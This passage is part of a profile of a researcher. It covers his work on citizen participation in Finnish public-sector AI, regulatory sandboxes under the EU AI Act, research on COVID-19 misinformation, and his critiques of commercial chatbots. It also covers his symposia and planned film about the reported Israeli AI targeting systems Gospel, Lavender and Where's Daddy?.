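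Drobotowicz and colleagues suggested that two workplace cultures, one built around experts and the other averse to risk, helped explain what practitioners did and where they held back. In a team interview that September, Kone Foundation's *AI is now entering our lives via public services* (2023), the researchers described hesitation about involving citizens in design. They also said fear for an organisation's reputation could make it less transparent. This can shield a bad system from criticism, because outsiders don't learn about its faults.

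Ten interviews can show which ideas some practitioners hold, but not how common those ideas are across Finland's public sector. The study also relied on interviewees' accounts of their own work and did not interview citizens. Separate research at the University of Helsinki offers some support. *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes citizens' views and critical debate as conspicuously missing from the development of automated decisions in public administration.

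Other researchers have taken up the three meanings of empowerment in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025). In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) cite the Finnish study and test two of its topics, transparency and control. They asked 205 Swiss residents to try a chatbot about upcoming ballots and then decide whether to donate their conversations for training an AI model. Some saw a label explaining the data, some got detailed controls over its use, and others got both or neither.

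Overall, 91.7% agreed to donate, and neither the label nor the controls made a significant difference. Because so many people agreed, an effect would have been hard to detect. But participants who had the detailed controls used them to restrict what the researchers could do with their data. This suggests that people may value control over how their data is used even when they would have agreed to donate anyway.

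Workshops were the project's most direct attempt to give people such a say. Drobotowicz was to lead sessions on digital citizenship and algorithmic literacy, the ability to examine and challenge a digital service. She had already led work on citizen engagement for the City of Helsinki AI Register, according to CRAI-CIS's *Karolina Drobotowicz*.

The clearest results came from welfare caseworkers. The team interviewed them, observed public organisations at work and ran design workshops. According to the Kone Foundation's summary, caseworkers found their work most meaningful when they had to adapt the law to a complicated case, and they did not want an algorithm to compromise that discretion. They welcomed help with translation and with finding information scattered across many documents.

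An agency could use this distinction to decide what to automate, though the boundary can be unclear. Software that chooses which documents a caseworker reads first can influence the decision, even if a person makes it.

### Regulatory sandboxes and the AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems by risk, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that affect access to essential public services and benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and make human oversight possible. Sawhney and Ana Paula Gonzalez Torres worried that public bodies would avoid useful projects because they were unsure how to comply.

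In a 2023 paper, they proposed using a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which an organisation can test a new system with a regulator for a limited time before putting it into service. Financial regulators were the first to use sandboxes. In the version for public services, the agency and the regulator would agree on a plan and on measures of success, then test the system on a limited number of people who had consented. The agency would also appoint an ombudsman and submit a plan for what to do if the system harmed someone.

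A single test would not be enough, because a machine-learning system can change whenever developers retrain it and can get worse if its users change. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney therefore combined the sandbox with machine learning operations (MLOps), the tools and routines that developers use to monitor, document and update a model. For example, if accuracy fell below an agreed level, the system would send an alert and someone would decide what to do. The MLOps records could help establish who was responsible for a mistake. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney also hoped that a citizen's complaint could lead to a correction in the model itself, which would spare other people the same error.

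They sorted participants into four groups by how much influence each would have. Regulators and the public body were the core group, which would design the sandbox and make the decisions. Citizens, civil society and suppliers of data and computing were active participants, who could help define the service, try it out and give feedback. Occasional participants such as EU bodies would provide expertise, and everyone else affected would be kept informed.

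This lets citizens take part in the process but gives them little power over it. If users told an agency that it should not automate a service at all, the agency and the regulator could go ahead anyway. Judged by Sawhney's work on contestation, this is a serious weakness. The Kone Foundation summary of the project still presents the role of civil society in sandboxes as a question to explore.

Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney had not yet tried the proposed framework with a public service. They acknowledged that a system could pass through a sandbox and still cause harm, and that people might mistake participation for an endorsement. Cost was another obstacle, as a seven-month trial of a delivery robot had cost the applicant €100,000.

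The law has also moved more slowly than they expected. The AI Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The high-risk duties in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation delayed them a few days beforehand, entering into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) explains. For public bodies, three dates now matter:

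- **2 August 2027:** the deadline for member states to set up national sandboxes, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.
- **2 December 2027:** the start of the Annex III duties.
- **2 August 2030:** the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities. Most other older systems are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

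In December 2026, a Finnish agency that uses AI to help decide on benefits does not yet have to meet these duties. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, only four months will remain before the duties begin, less time than the delivery robot's trial took.

### Migrants' services and COVID-19 misinformation

Two other projects at Aalto dealt with trust in public bodies. In September 2022, Sawhney received a Strategic Research Council grant for Trust-M, a project to design inclusive and trustworthy digital services for migrants in Finland. As an academic, he had received his own residence permit in under ten days, a process he said normally took far longer. Trust-M overlapped with Civic Agency in AI, and three of its researchers, including Sawhney, worked on the interviews with practitioners.

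The other project was a three-year study of crisis narratives with the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare (THL), also funded by the Research Council. It combined qualitative research with computer analysis of news, health communications and social media. In 2024 Sawhney, Ali Unlu, Tuukka Tammi and others published four papers on COVID-19. The papers covered misinformation and attitudes to vaccines in Finland, the stories that circulated in Twitter communities, the effect of bots on health communication, and the difficulties these caused for health agencies.

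This research is in some tension with the library example. To study attitudes to vaccines on social media, researchers have to infer what people think from their posts, often without those people knowing. A study of patterns across a population is much less threatening than a file on one reader. But the same methods could serve either purpose, so it matters who holds the data and what they may do with it.

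### The project after Sawhney

Vuorimaa took charge of Civic Agency in AI, and Aalto University lists Kajava and Antti Rannisto as the team. The Research Council's funding runs until August 2027. The group has also released an open dataset of EU texts about AI, which adds company communications and news coverage to the policy documents and consultation responses.

Rannisto's work included citizens, whom the practitioner interviews had left out. In *Trust‐Affording Action*, Rannisto and Vainionpää (2025) studied how Finns came to trust the country's COVID-19 tracing app and Kela's algorithmic services. They found that trust often came from habit and intuition, and that people also used rules of thumb to decide whether to rely on a service. This complicates the project's hopes for algorithmic literacy, because people who already trust an institution may see little reason to learn how its software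 works, even when they have good grounds to question it.

Sawhney's team wanted to influence the Finnish government and the EU, and worked closely with public bodies. Kela may receive data from the joint research for its own studies. But neither Aalto nor the Kone Foundation names a public body that changed its practice because of the project.

The largest recent attempt to ask Finns about AI in public services was an online discussion that the Finnish innovation fund Sitra and the technology company Reaktor held in autumn 2025, with nearly 6,500 participants. Sitra's *Finns expect the use of AI in public services to be transparent* reports that participants also wanted humans to stay in control. Sitra used the discussion to develop a rulebook for democratic AI.

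## Views on AI and work on AI in warfare

After leaving Aalto, Sawhney became a visiting researcher at the Research Institute of the University of the Arts Helsinki. In December 2025 the university made him a docent, a title it awards for significant research or artistic merit. He gave his views on AI in an interview with the university. He stated most of them briefly, without a full argument, and some of the reasoning has to be inferred from his earlier projects.

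### AI as a tool

Sawhney regards AI as one tool among several, alongside social science, design, art and law, and thinks the social aim should come first. He was already using machine learning at MIT. Starting from the problem has a practical advantage, since a benefits office that asks why people abandon their applications may discover that it needs a shorter form rather than a chatbot. The view also fits his and Kajava's objection to sentences in which "AI" acts by itself, since people are responsible for how they use a tool.

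Sawhney is interested in what people and machines can do together, and mentions AI as a partner in composing music and as support for human counsellors.

The best reply is that a new tool can change what people try to do. If software makes an action quick and easy, people may do far more of it, so the choice of tool becomes part of the moral question. A good example is the military systems Sawhney wants to make a film about, which he thinks increase the speed and scale of killing. The comparison with a tool also gets weaker as a system makes more decisions without a person. His earlier remark to Aalto University, that technology has "a crucial role" but people must consider its social and political side, is more consistent with these points.

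Sawhney does not appear to have said anything publicly about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), loss of human control or extinction risk.

### Language models and corporate control

Sawhney does not use commercial chatbots, or the large language models behind them, in his research, teaching or personal work. He objects to their uncritical use and lists bias, disinformation, loss of privacy, copyright infringement and environmental damage as problems. He says even his colleagues use them uncritically.

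A careful user can deal with some of these problems by checking answers against a reliable source, which will catch false statements, and by keeping personal details out of conversations. Checking does nothing about copyright, because the developer copied the books before the user typed a question. Care only partly helps with bias. A recruiter who reads one candidate's summary at a time may never notice that the model describes one group less favourably than another.

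His refusal to use commercial chatbots goes further than his stated objection, which is to uncritical use. Critical use should then be acceptable, and refusing it also gives up benefits such as the translation help that welfare caseworkers in his own Aalto project wanted. The refusal makes more sense as a protest against how companies built the models and who controls them. It covers only commercial products, so a university could still run a freely available model on its own computers. That would keep a migrant's questions away from an outside company, though the model could still be biased.

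Sawhney also objects that when a few big technology companies control the data and infrastructure of AI, civil society loses democratic agency and oversight. A company can change a model that a public service depends on, or raise its price, without voters having a say.

Regulation and freely available models can reduce that dependence. But public ownership does not guarantee oversight either. The discriminatory algorithms that Sawhney and his colleagues cited belonged to the Dutch tax authority, and the Israeli army reportedly developed its own targeting software. Breaking up the technology companies would not have helped the people affected by those systems, who needed someone outside the institution with the power to inspect the software and stop its use.

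### The MIT study of ChatGPT users

Sawhney also says that if AI reduces people's agency or critical thinking, "we are heading in the wrong direction". He says a recent MIT study of young students found such an effect. He does not name the study, but it is almost certainly *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which came from the Media Lab, where he earned his doctorate.

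The team recruited 60 students aged 18 to 39 from universities around Boston, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. Of these, 54 wrote three essays each, with 20 minutes per essay, on questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used Google without AI answers, and the third used no tools. Each student wore a cap of electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG), which the researchers used to estimate how strongly activity in different regions was connected.

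Connectivity was strongest in the students without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 of the students swapped conditions and wrote again on an earlier topic. Those who went from ChatGPT to no tools showed more connectivity than before, but less than students who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues called the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

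Kosmyna herself warned against reading too much into this. More connectivity can mean that someone is thinking harder, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or are overwhelmed. Students who switched to ChatGPT in the fourth session also showed more connectivity, which fits poorly with the simple claim that chatbots switch the brain off.

In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a design like this needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also pointed out that students who let ChatGPT write part of an essay may feel less ownership because they wrote less of it. If handing work to a machine builds up cognitive debt, the Google group should have shown some, but they could quote from their essays as well as the group without tools could.

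The study gives Sawhney less support than he suggests, because it measured brain connectivity, ownership and quotation in a few dozen adults and did not test critical thinking.

Later research is closer to his concern. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility of a cycle in which students hand mental work to AI, become worse at doing it themselves and then need AI more. Older students and those with more AI experience were not reliably more careful. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces this idea to a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues. A survey cannot easily separate the effect of AI from the habits of students who choose to rely on it, so the cycle is still a hypothesis.

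Sawhney put his value judgement as a conditional, so it does not depend on any of these studies. It matters which skills people lose and whether they chose to lose them, even though people have always handed skills over to tools and few miss doing long division by hand. The educational psychologist Guido Makransky told Nature, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that chatbots work best when they ask students reflective questions instead of giving answers. If so, the same software could weaken or strengthen critical thinking, depending on how a teacher uses it.

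### Knowledge graphs

Sawhney's research team has looked at knowledge graphs as a way to make the output of language models more trustworthy and easier to explain. A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Each fact links two things by a named relation, and each link can carry a note of where the fact came from. A city might store these invented facts about a language course:

| Thing | Relation | Thing |
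|---|---|---|
| Evening Finnish course | is open to | residents of Espoo |
| Evening Finnish course | requires | a residence permit |
| Evening Finnish course | takes place in | Tapiola library |

Suppose someone asks in Arabic whether she can join the course. The language model turns her question into a search of the graph, which returns the two conditions. The model puts them into an Arabic sentence, with a link to the city's rule. If the answer is wrong, an official can find the faulty fact and correct it for everybody. A model answering without the graph might produce a plausible condition that no rule contains, and nobody could trace its source.

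The graph cannot supply a fact that nobody entered, and if a rule in it is outdated, the system will present that rule with a convincing source. The model can still misinterpret the question or state the answer incorrectly. *Knowledge Graphs* (2025) notes that accurate graphs are hard to build and that specialists usually check them by hand, so a city would need to pay for this work every time its rules changed. Using a graph also does not resolve concerns about copyright or corporate control if the model that reads it is commercial.

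It suits eligibility rules better than the discretionary decisions that the caseworkers wanted to keep making themselves. The interview includes no results from the team's work on knowledge graphs, so it is unclear how much the graphs improved the answers.

### The reported Israeli targeting systems

A network of relations can describe people as well as language courses. Yossi Sariel, who headed the Israeli signals intelligence division Unit 8200, wrote a book in 2021 about a "target machine" that would look for potential targets by analysing their social connections. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes the book and the tools that the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza since the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Sawhney's planned film concerns three of them:

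- The Gospel produces lists of buildings to attack, including the family homes of suspected militants.
- Lavender gives people a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group.
- Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people marked as targets and alerts operators when they enter a particular place, often the family home.

Most of what the public knows about Israel's AI targeting systems comes from two investigations by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel, one of these systems, could generate targets almost automatically, much faster than people had before.

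In April 2024, +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's article on Lavender, which used six intelligence officers as sources. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, Democracy Now! reported. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a source who spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. At that rate, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Sariel had wanted a machine to remove what he called a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The army had previously reserved such killings for senior Hamas operatives and assessed each one thoroughly, Fortune (2024) reported.

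Human Rights Watch used a 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI to work out how Lavender probably functions. The software starts with people the army already suspects and searches surveillance data for features they share. It then scores the rest of the population on those features, and officers decide how high a score makes someone a target. Being in a chat group with a suspect could raise the score, and so could repeatedly changing phones or addresses, as civilians who have lost their homes in a war do.

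The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

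The presentation is hard to reconcile with part of this denial, since it described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that had been in use in Gaza since 2021. It does not show how officers used the results after October 2023. Both accounts could be partly true, because an army can require a proper check while its officers skip it under pressure. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the tools seem to have been used more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool which does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but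 did not confirm further technical details.

### Contestations.AI

Six months after the Lavender article, Sawhney organised Contestations.AI, a symposium on AI, human rights and warfare, with Antti Tarvainen and Salla-Maaria Laaksonen of the University of Helsinki. The name recalls his work on open disagreement in design. The symposium took place at the Train Factory in Helsinki on 23 October 2024. *Contestations.AI*, a report by HIIT, a Helsinki computing institute that helped to fund the event, records more than 500 people in the hall and on the livestream, and over 35 invited experts.

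The talks covered autonomous weapons, humanitarian law, wartime disinformation and European policy, with Gaza and Ukraine as the main cases. According to Aalto University's *Contestations.ai*, the organisers also wanted to examine corporate interests in war. They included people who use similar technology to investigate abuses, as the research groups Forensic Architecture and Bellingcat do. Media artists showed experimental work alongside the talks. Sawhney moderated the panel on autonomous weapons, whose seven members included the computer scientist Ingmar Weber and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, according to a blog post from Weber's institute, I2SC, also titled *Contestations.ai*.

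The organisers put recordings of the sessions online. They had also hoped to develop an "action agenda" for research and policy, but HIIT's report does not mention a finished one. The report also does not list military officers among the groups that took part. This was a weakness for an event named after contestation, because few people there disagreed with the critics of military AI.

### The Delft workshop and the AI Act

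Sawhney's next event, a three-hour workshop in Delft, in the Netherlands, on 14 November 2025, did include a military officer. He opened it with Petter Ericson, an AI researcher, as part of the Global AI Policy Summit. The panel included Ilse Verdiesen, a colonel and research fellow at the Dutch defence academy; Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI; and a policy specialist from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. The programme, *Deep Dive Workshop*, published by the host, the AI centre Mondai, allotted 80 minutes to the panel and 45 for participants to discuss the issues and agree on outcomes.

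One subject was a gap in the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's drafters considered international law a better framework for weapons. From December 2027, the Act will require agencies that use AI to help decide on housing benefit to keep logs and allow for human oversight, but it will not require the same of armies that use AI to help choose whom to bomb.

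Removing the exemption would not have protected anyone in Gaza, because the Act does not govern how the Israeli military uses its own software there. The workshop also complained that the Act has hardly any enforceable rules on European technology that contributes to human rights violations elsewhere, a complaint more relevant to such cases. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, from a coalition of organisations and individuals, goes further and asks companies and states to stop supplying AI for military "kill chains".

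The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters whatever software they use, but compliance is hard to check. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for UN discussions in Geneva that June, warns that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test whether its use is lawful.

The Delft programme listed possible results, with question marks: a white paper or article, a follow-up workshop, and a decision by the summit's network to join the Stop Killer Robots campaign. There is no sign that any of these happened. The organisers also planned another Contestations.AI symposium for 2026, but there seems to be no announcement or report of one.

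### The planned film

Sawhney's documentary project, *Where's Daddy?*, is named after the phone-tracking system. He describes the concept as personal, based on research and partly fictional. It would be about fathers and sons in war, both combatants and civilians, whose deaths he thinks people accept too easily. His own father died in June 2025, the same week Israel bombed Iran, where Sawhney had spent his childhood.

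If the officers' account is right, the main check before approving a strike on a person Lavender had marked was whether that person was male. A film about fathers would deal directly with that check, and with the families who were at home when the bomb fell. The subject may seem strange at first because about 10,000 of the 14,800 people whom Gaza's Hamas-run media office had counted as killed by late November 2023 were women and children.

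Mixing fact with fiction will be difficult here. The IDF disputes accounts of how the systems work, so viewers will need to know which scenes rest on testimony and which Sawhney invented. Many of the men in this story are dead, so they can't tell their own stories on camera as the children in *Flying Paper* could.

The film is at an early stage. Sawhney's University of the Arts Helsinki page says he is still "conceptualizing" it, and there is no public sign of a finished script, a shoot or a release date.
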